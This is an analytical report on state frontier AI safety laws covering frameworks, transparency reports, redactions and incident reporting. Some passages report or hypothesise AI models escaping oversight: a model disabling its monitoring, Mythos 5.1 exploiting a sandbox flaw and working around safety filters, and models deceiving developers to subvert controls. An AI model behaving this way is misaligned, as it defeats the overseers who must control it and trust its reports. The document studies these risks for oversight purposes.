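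The developer must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's framework divides this work into detection and triage, then investigation and response, and finally reporting to outside authorities.

Governance covers the internal arrangements to ensure that staff carry out the framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models. The developer also describes how it revisits and updates the framework. Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. As part of describing its update process, the developer must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so each company sets its own threshold.

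The last topic is the risk from using frontier models inside the company, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. A model that writes code and runs experiments in a laboratory could disable its monitoring before anyone outside the company has access to the model. Anthropic's compliance framework has thresholds for "Sabotage and Loss of Control", one of which concerns models that can automate AI research. Anthropic revised that threshold in June and July 2026.

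### How much detail the states require

California and Illinois require a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them.

A company might write that it consults outside experts on biological risks where appropriate. This may be enough in California, because it describes an approach. It hardly seems a detailed account of how the company handles outside assessment, because it leaves out who the experts are, what access they get and when the company consults them. The word "handles" also suggests actual practice, whereas a company can have an approach to something it has never done.

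New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the act, so it could specify how much detail a framework needs. It may also consider requiring developers to send their frameworks to the state. California has no comparable general power over frameworks, and the Carnegie study of SB 53 by Singer and colleagues lists the level of detail among the choices the state has to make early in implementation. The difference may not last long in practice, because a developer will probably prefer to publish one framework for the whole country, and from January 2027 that framework will have to meet New York's standard.

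### The abandoned ban on risky releases

None of the acts limits how dangerous a released model may be. A company could publish a rule that it will release a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons whenever it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It could then follow that rule without breaching the framework duty.

New York came close to setting a limit in June 2025, when its first version of the RAISE Act barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts apply a similar test in ordinary negligence cases, weighing the likelihood and size of a harm against the burden of preventing it. If a developer's tests showed that its model gave beginners real help with a pathogen, and its safeguards failed against one determined user in twenty, the state could have argued under the June 2025 text that no reasonable company would release the model, whatever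 the developer's own policy allowed. Under the text in force from January, the state can ask only whether the developer followed its framework, published the required information and was honest about the risk.

Governor Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked specificity has some merit here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier AI frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. If nobody can reliably quantify a model's risk, a company could not know in advance which releases were unlawful. But other manufacturers face much the same uncertainty under negligence law, and the ban would have given the state some power over a developer with a weak framework.

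The New York and Illinois acts expressly leave duties and remedies under other laws in place, so the victims of an AI-assisted attack could still sue a developer for negligence. But they could sue only after the attack, whereas the ban would have applied before the release.

### The argument for enforcing a company's own promises

Without a limit on risk, the laws depend on the promises that developers choose to make. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Anthropic, which supported the act, argues that it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition intensifies. The argument has four steps:

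1. Developers state specific commitments about catastrophic risk.
2. The law makes those commitments binding.
3. Outsiders can see when a developer breaks one.
4. Developers therefore behave more safely than they otherwise would.

Each step is open to doubt, and researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence on the first two.

### How specific the promises are

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by making it vague. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how vague the published frameworks are. They scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after signing the Seoul commitments, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against defined limits, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. They scored each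 framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
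| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. Some wording had also become looser. Google DeepMind first said that its safety case for a model "will be updated", and later that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI first promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and later said that it "may" do so.

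The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. They scored the documents without examining what the companies did, so a company with careful staff and a short policy would do badly. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Scores also depend on the measure used. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% where SaferAI gave it 21%, though both gave Google DeepMind 20%. The study used Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025, not the framework the company later wrote for SB 53. It is therefore better evidence that the voluntary frameworks contained little that a law could enforce than that any particular company was unsafe.

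Companies could make their frameworks more specific. A company that matched the best existing framework for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Developers can adopt boards, risk officers and internal auditors like those already used in banking and aviation. For risk analysis, the best practices reach only 39%, which suggests that frameworks are vague partly because developers don't know how to measure the risks.

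Legal liability could make the wording even vaguer. xAI's framework of 30 December 2025, published two days before SB 53 took effect, allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Six months later, xAI replaced this threshold with general criteria for acceptable risk. Concern about liability may explain the change, but xAI gave no reason for it. Meta added 57 commitments to its framework in April 2026, so not all developers have responded to the law by promising less.

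The usual reply to the worry about vagueness is that publication itself creates pressure to be specific. When one company publishes a detailed threshold, its competitors can less easily claim that such detail is impossible, and regulators and investors can ask why they haven't done the same. New York's requirement of detail should add to this pressure, but a developer could still describe a very permissive policy in great detail.

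### How firmly the promises bind

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", but it does not have to change anything or publish the results of the review. If it makes a material modification at any time, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the acts defines "material", sets a standard for the justification or requires an official to approve the change.

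The 30 days start when the company modifies its framework. A company could apparently relax a rule on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed rule on 10 March, and publish the change and its reasons on 31 March. A prosecutor might argue that a company has to comply with its published framework until it publishes another, but the acts do not make this explicit. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have only five business days to give the European AI Office an update, along with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.

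A commitment therefore binds a developer only until the developer changes it. Supporters of the laws can answer that developers need some flexibility because the field moves quickly, and that a company must at least make the change publicly and defend it. How much this constrains the company depends on what it publishes.

Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, the developers had weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230, or 75%. This figure overstates the retreat because it leaves out 173 new commitments, which lower the share to 48% when included.

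Developers described eight of the revisions in some form, such as a changelog or an announcement. For 64% of the material changes, the developer's account did not make clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not even mention the general type of commitment. The accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

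The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu used Claude models for much of the classification and no other person checked it independently. The models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. The basic pattern held in a sample reclassified with different models.

The 30-day rule shows no sign yet of making revisions easier to follow. The unidentified share was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. xAI published no account of its 30 June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. If these amount to a material modification under SB 53, xAI had until 30 July to publish a justification.

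The rule is part of the problem because it requires a company to explain why it changed its framework but not to list what it changed. A company can comply by writing that it has updated its thresholds to reflect new evidence. Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. They could do much of this by publishing a redline, a copy with every edit marked, which would take little work because they already have both texts. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its voluntary policy, but not for the largest revision.

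### Anthropic's revisions of February and March 2026

Anthropic has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, is a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, is the one it uses for SB 53. OpenAI similarly separates its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, from its Frontier Governance Framework. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary document is probably not enforceable as part of its frontier AI framework.

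Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy on 24 February 2026. The changes included:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Pause if a model needs a stricter security standard that is not yet in place | Delay a highly capable model if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while Anthropic keeps a significant lead |
| Deleting weights | Delete a model's weights in certain security situations | No such commitment |
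| When to reassess risk | After a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms) or six months of further improvements | A risk report every three to six months |
| Other dangerous capabilities | Keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | No such commitment |

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. In a passage that Zhu quotes, the company said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". It also said it would continue to set out the risks it thinks the whole industry needs to address together.

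This argument is serious because if one cautious company stops while its competitors carry on, the pause may achieve little except putting less cautious companies ahead. But a developer could use the same reasoning to drop almost any expensive safety promise. If the pause had been part of Anthropic's SB 53 framework, the act would have required the company to publish this justification, but no state official could have rejected it.

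The published account ran to about 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes that Zhu counted. Readers could learn from it that the promise to pause had been removed, but not that the list of other dangerous capabilities had also been removed.

Six days after that rewrite, on 2 March, Anthropic revised its compliance framework. According to the changelog, it changed the risk tiers in all four of the framework's risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments" and introduced preliminary tiers for harmful manipulation. That explanation probably counts as a justification under SB 53, which does not require a changelog. But readers cannot tell from the entry whether any tier became stricter or looser. They also could not compare the texts on the portal that hosts the framework, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier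 versions from it by the time Zhu collected the documents. As a result, the public knows far more about how Anthropic changed its voluntary policy than about how it changed the framework that the law covers.

All three acts prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company could therefore face a penalty for telling the public it was following its voluntary policy while ignoring it, but not for openly dropping the policy.

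### Whether outsiders can see a breach

Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish something. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues note. It is harder for outsiders to check promises about what happens inside the company, such as whether staff ran a test properly, executives read the results, or a safeguard was working on the day of a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited. It attributes this partly to the fact that most frameworks are new, public information is scarce, and there are no standardised external audits.

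Legally protected employees, confidential reports to the state and, from 2028, the Illinois auditor may reveal some breaches that the public cannot see. Breaches will still be hard to identify if the framework is worded vaguely. An auditor can establish whether a company tested a model every six months, but can do little to verify a promise to test "when appropriate".

There is less evidence for the final step of the argument, that developers behave more safely as a result. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company just large enough to count as a large frontier developer, which means that much of the pressure has to come from reputation. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. That could help a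 company's safety team argue against skipping a test that the company has publicly promised to run, but it is less likely to move a developer that never wanted to make the promise. Stelling and colleagues also warn that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, in which case the documents could improve while the practices stay the same.

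## Publishing risk assessments when a model is released

A framework describes how a developer assesses its models in general. Each time the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report on that model. A large developer's report must summarise the results of its assessments.

Developers must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so customers, researchers and state officials may get it only when the model comes out. Developers sometimes give more notice. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI published an update on the model's cybersecurity abilities and left the fuller test results for the system card at launch. None of the three acts would have required the earlier update.

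### What a report must contain

The basic report that every frontier developer must publish covers seven practical items, from the company's website to the model's intended uses. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four further matters:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out on the model under its framework
2. the results of those assessments
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
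4. any other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model

The enacted texts require risk assessment summaries only from large frontier developers, though the Future of Privacy Forum describes them as a duty of all frontier developers. The California State Assembly committee analysis lists the lighter report for smaller companies among the late changes to SB 53.

A developer can put all of this in a system card. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that publishing the results of pre-release tests in such a card has become common practice, so the acts mostly make an existing practice mandatory. They also require the information to be public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* points out that the EU's AI Act instead requires similar disclosures to go directly to regulators.

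The acts set no minimum length or level of detail for a summary. A large developer could arguably summarize an assessment, its result and the outside involvement in three sentences: "We tested whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. It stayed below our threshold. One outside firm reviewed the tests." The California and Illinois acts encourage but do not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice. New York's act does not include this encouragement, but its new office may consider further publication requirements, which gives New York the clearest route to requiring more.

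Only Illinois requires the four summaries to be in a machine-readable format, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The act does not define "machine-readable", but federal law on government data uses the term for formats that a computer can easily process without human help or loss of meaning. A data file with one row per test would fit that definition better than a long PDF full of charts. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives the purpose of the requirement as "to facilitate verification of model claims". A data file would make it easier to compare models or companies, but it would not help anyone find out whether the scores in it are true.

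### The first year in Illinois

During 2027 Illinois will require transparency reports but not yet frameworks. A large developer that releases a model in March 2027 might therefore argue that it made no assessments "pursuant to" a framework and so has nothing to summarise.

This argument fails for a company that has already written a framework to comply with another state's law. The Illinois act defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, regardless of why the company wrote them. A framework written for SB 53 meets that definition, so the company would have to summarise the assessments it made under it.

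A large developer could publish empty summaries only if it had no framework anywhere, and having none would break the California and New York laws. This gap would become serious only if both laws stopped applying during 2027.

The timetable also leaves unclear when Illinois can first penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. The penalty clause covers such a failure and has no delayed start date, so the Attorney General could try to use it in 2027 against a company that broke the framework it wrote for California. The company would answer that Illinois imposes no duty to comply until 2028. That seems the better reading, since a penalty normally applies only where there is a duty.

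### What counts as a release

In the acts, "deploy" covers letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. A single third party is enough, even if the developer doesn't charge money or announce anything. A company's own staff are not third parties, so purely internal use does not trigger a public report.

If a developer offers an unreleased model to twelve selected banks so they can find flaws in their own software, this is a deployment, even if the developer calls it a preview. The exception for development and evaluation applies only where one of those is the primary purpose of the access. The programme is harder to classify if the banks also send the developer weekly notes on the model's mistakes. If they pay for access and rely on the output, evaluation looks secondary.

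Anthropic has published system cards for models of this kind. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, and its September card covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted people and organisations can use directly.

Developers do not have to publish a transparency report when they give a model to outsiders only for testing. This is sensible because they need those tests to write the report. But incidents can happen at this stage too. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it in the September card. If the company had decided not to release the model after the incident, it would not have had to publish a report, and the public might never have heard about it.

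The duty also applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. If a developer replaces the model behind its chatbot without telling anyone, whether the duty applies still depends only on the size of the change. The acts let developers set the test for this in their frameworks. A small adjustment to the model's tone should not require a new report, but further training that takes the model past one of the developer's own danger thresholds should, under any criterion the developer could defend.

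Ten small updates could each fall short of "substantial" but together produce a much more capable model. A sound framework would compare each new version with the last one the developer reported on, rather than with the version it replaces, but the acts do not require this.

The laws are also unclear about whether changing only a model's safeguards creates a "modified version" of it. Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. If Anthropic had released only Fable and removed the filters a month later, the danger to the public would have risen a great deal. A lawyer could argue that the model had not been modified because its weights were the same. The counter-argument is that the old report's summaries of risk and safeguards would no longer describe what customers were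 using.

Developers revise their cards after release by choice, since the acts contain no general duty to correct or update a report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log. Within four weeks, OpenAI had clarified its alignment tests, corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test, and added appendices on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A transparency report can be part of a larger document, so a developer can report on a new model in an appendix.

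### Checking one system card against the list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good test case. Anthropic has not disclosed whether this model passed the computing threshold, so we assume for this check that it did.

| Required item | What Anthropic provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Website | anthropic.com, on the cover | Yes |
| Means of contact | A link to its support page | Yes |
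| Release date | The date on the cover; Anthropic publishes each card alongside the release | Yes |
| Languages | A statement that Claude is "multilingual" and that quality varies by language | Doubtful |
| Kinds of output | Text only | Yes |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable 5.1; use by vetted people and organisations for Mythos 5.1 | Yes |
| Restrictions on use | A link to its usage policy, and a description of what the safeguards block | Yes |
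| Summary of risk assessments | Tests on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research | Yes |
| Summary of results | The model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but cannot replace the rare experts needed for a new one; the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low", up from "very low" | Yes |
| Third-party involvement | Anthropic ran most tests itself; it names outside bodies such as METR and describes what they did | Yes |
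| Other steps under the framework | Real-time filters, a bug bounty programme and controls against theft of the weights | Yes |

The doubtful item is "the languages supported", which the acts require developers to disclose. Anthropic's general description of the model does not name any languages, but a later chapter gives results for multilingual tests, and a list of languages there might be enough.

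The card easily satisfies the four harder items. It has more than 200 pages, and large parts of it, such as the chapters on the model's welfare and its coding scores, go beyond what the acts require. It is probably better than most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies, praised Anthropic for continuous, industry-leading transparency. For a release in 2027, Anthropic would also have to supply the summaries in a form that meets Illinois's requirements.

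### Summaries and the evidence behind them

A summary describes a test and its outcome without the evidence an outsider would need to check them. In the September card, for instance, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. To check this, a virologist would need the questions, the model's answers, the instructions it received and the exact version of the model tested. The acts do not require a developer to publish any of these or give them to the state.

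A short summary can also omit details that affect its meaning. In the summary of its findings on biological and autonomy risks, Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final version of the model. According to the more detailed pages, however, several biological scores came from an earlier version without safeguards, because the model's refusals had lowered its scores. Using the earlier version was a reasonable way to measure what the model can do, but someone who read only the summary would not know about it.

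The same pages report that the chemistry experts who tested the model disagreed about how helpful it was. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four, a difference that an average score would have hidden.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes 28 criteria, in six categories, for good reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It argues that existing reports often contain too little information for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests.

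Simula's 2026 *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* came to a similar conclusion about the performance tests in Anthropic's June system card. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they depended on internal software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices across the industry, but also that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how it compared models and about test questions that may have leaked into training data.

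*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers' system cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and say little about their methods. It also cites analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting has declined. The acts require a summary of the "extent" of outside involvement, which does not clearly include the evaluators' names, how long they had or what access they got. A developer could describe both a weekend test by two contractors and a month-long study with full access as "external experts tested the model".

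In a 2026 study, Leon Staufer and other researchers examined 30 chat, browser and workflow agents, using available information and correspondence with the developers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had published an agent-specific system card for only four. They had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 and no data from third-party tests for 23. These agents are products built on AI models, and many of their makers may not be frontier developers, so the figures do not measure compliance with the state laws. They do suggest that safety reporting is inconsistent where the law does not require it.

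The other count covers the summaries of training data that the EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* graded 38 of the 39 summaries its researchers had found against the text of the law and its explanatory note. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the researchers thought another 20 models had no summary. The analysis was preliminary and covers training data rather than danger. But it suggests that companies may publish poor summaries even when the law requires them and official guidance sets out the contents, and the American acts offer less guidance.

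### What a developer may redact

A developer may redact a transparency report on the same grounds as its framework: to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may also remove anything another law requires it to keep secret. Each redaction must be "necessary" for one of these purposes, and the developer must explain it and keep the original for five years. A proper explanation might read: "We have removed the names of two pathogens from this table to protect public safety." No official has to approve the redaction, but if the state sued, a court could review whether it was necessary.

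The acts do not let developers redact information merely because it is embarrassing or commercially sensitive. In its Preparedness Framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, but allows itself to redact or summarise "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Intellectual property is a wider category than trade secrets, but the narrower statutory grounds apply to any document that the acts require.

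The redaction rule has a large gap because summaries always leave things out. A developer that redacts part of its report must explain why and keep the unredacted information for five years. But leaving material out of a summary arguably isn't redaction, so the developer would not have to explain the omission or keep the material, including the test transcripts on which the summary is based.

Readers may have to rely on a developer's conclusion without seeing all the evidence, as with Anthropic's assessment of its own research speed. In the September card, the company states that its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Such a doubling is one of the two signs it looks for when judging whether a model has become dangerous in this respect. Many of the measures are in its August risk report, but Anthropic removed them from the public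 version as sensitive. It disclosed the removal, as the acts require for redacted documents, but outsiders cannot judge whether the conclusion is right.

### False and misleading statements

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk of their models or how they handle that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about how they carry out their frameworks. It applies to executives' interviews and blog posts as well as transparency reports.

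A statement is exempt only if the developer made it "in good faith" and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". If an engineer misconfigures a test of biological abilities, normal checks miss the error, and the company publishes a score that is too low, the exemption should protect the company. It should not protect a chief executive who sincerely tells a journalist that an untested model cannot help anyone build a weapon, because the belief is honest but not reasonable. Once a company discovers its mistake, it can no longer repeat the score in good faith. This gives it a reason to correct the report, even though the acts do not expressly require a correction.

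A statement can be "misleading" without being "false". For example, a company would mislead readers if it ran eight tests and wrote that its model "passed five safety tests", leaving out the three it failed. Complete silence about a danger probably doesn't count as a statement, but a large developer that left a required result out of its report could still face a penalty for publishing a non-compliant document.

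The first public dispute of this kind concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, Fortune (2026) reported. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. According to that clarification, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. The group answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release, according to Fortune.

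OpenAI has the stronger argument on the false-statement rule, because it told readers how it interpreted the framework and they could see what it had and had not done. Following the framework is a separate duty, and the explanation does not settle whether OpenAI met it. If the explanation changed the framework's meaning rather than clarifying it, OpenAI should arguably have published a modified framework with a justification. The episode also shows that a transparency report can be useful even when it is contentious, because an outside group could compare OpenAI's published promise with its published account of the release.

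### What publication is meant to achieve

In the findings of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, California's legislature expected transparency to advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". To serve those aims, a report must give different readers different information.

A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent work on its systems would want to know how often the agent exceeds its permissions. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The acts would require a developer to publish this figure only if it formed part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. Investors can also learn from the card that Anthropic now rates the risk from misaligned models higher than before because of recent incidents.

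Researchers need more detailed reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that some developers already share many details of their tests with selected bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. It argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts find weaknesses in the methods.

Lawmakers may gain the most from even a short summary. In its September card, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Lawmakers can understand why that matters without reading the test transcripts. But a report describes a model at release, and lawmakers also need to know what happens afterwards. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, finds that the public still does not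 know how common harms and serious incidents are.

Critics object that nobody can check what developers write. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". That is too harsh on the transparency report, which must include results as well as plans, but the act does lack a routine check on those results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that outsiders may struggle to verify a report's contents, but judges that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That judgment is more convincing for outright lies, which an employee could expose, than for flattering choices about which tests to run and how to describe them.

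Reports could also reveal too much. A list of the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a detailed account of how a model evaded DNA screening might help someone order a pathogen. Developers can report useful results without including such details. For example, Anthropic's card discloses that in a test of screening evasion, Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, but it omits the design that worked.

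*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines the same trade-off for reviews in which outside assessors work inside a company. It compares publishing nothing, disclosing only that a review took place, publishing a summary and publishing a detailed report. A summary gives the public some information about the findings and takes less work to screen for sensitive material than a detailed report. In the version the paper describes, the developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. Under the state laws, the developer writes the summary, and outside evaluators have no right to see or correct what it writes about their work.

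## What developers must report to the state in confidence

Transparency reports cover a model only when its developer releases it. To learn what happens before and after release, the three states also require two kinds of confidential report. Large developers must submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. In California, both go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and in New York, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, both go to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports also go to the Attorney General.

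### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's own staff usually use a new model first. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that models used inside a company will usually be more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. The gap could widen as developers use AI to speed up their own research, and governments would then know less and less about what the best models can do. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its coming model Astra until it had stronger security controls. A law that covered only released models would not have applied to Astra at that point.

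A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. For example, before letting a new model run experiments overnight unsupervised, a company might test whether the model would sabotage the experiments or switch off its monitoring. The company must send the state a summary of that assessment even if it never releases the model.

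Developers can depart from the three-month schedule, but the states differ on whether an agency must agree. In California the developer specifies another "reasonable" schedule and informs Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to agree, although the state could argue in court that a summary every two years was not reasonable. In New York the developer can request a different schedule, which applies only if the office agrees. The Illinois wording is ambiguous. The developer specifies the schedule and communicates it "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which could mean that the agency must agree to the schedule or only to the updates. The legislature more likely meant the schedule, since an agency has little reason to negotiate over updates.

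A larger gap is that the duty covers "any" assessment the developer has made but does not require the developer to make one. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously. The framework duty partly fixes this, because a large developer must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use and then do what it described. But the developer decides how often and how thoroughly to assess. The acts also don't specify what the summary must contain, so a company could send a single paragraph.

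The acts also do not define "internal use". Giving a model to a company's programmers plainly counts, but running it through a hacking test might count either as internal use or as part of developing the model. A developer that treated testing as development could leave the dangers of its own testing out of the summaries, even though companies are most likely to switch safeguards off during testing.

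An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. Amendments in September 2025 replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025). Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected that the three-month schedule was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. California and Illinois officials must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and New York has a similar rule.

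Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that reporting on a regular schedule, rather than at each launch, saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three acts define a critical safety incident identically, as any of these events:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
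2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers must report theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if it injures even one person, and the injury does not have to be serious. Property damage does not count for either. If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's data without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control.

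The acts are less clear about how much harm a catastrophic risk must cause when it materialises for the incident to be reportable. Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon to a terrorist, whose attack kills five people. Five deaths are far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so one can argue that no such risk has materialised. Arnold and Llerena read the clause this way. But one can also argue that the risk did materialise and the attack killed fewer people than it might have. The acts refer only to "harm", without an amount, so a cautious developer would report the attack.

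Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt, and summaries of the law often omit it. For example, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, describes the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages.

### Deadlines

| | California | New York | Illinois |
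|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk | 24 hours from discovering the risk | 24 hours from discovering the risk |

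CSIS gives the ordinary Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the enacted Illinois text sets it at 72 hours.

The starting point can matter as much as the number of days. Suppose a security team finds odd entries in a model's activity logs on 1 March. On 4 March the team has good reason to believe that the model has been deceiving the company in a dangerous way, and on 20 March it confirms this. The Illinois deadline is 7 March. The California deadline is 19 March if the company "discovered" the incident on 4 March, but 4 April if discovery means confirmation.

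New York's clause has two starting points joined by "or". The company might argue that it can choose the later one and report by 23 March, 72 hours after it confirmed the incident. That reading would make the words about reasonable belief pointless, so 7 March is the safer date in New York too.

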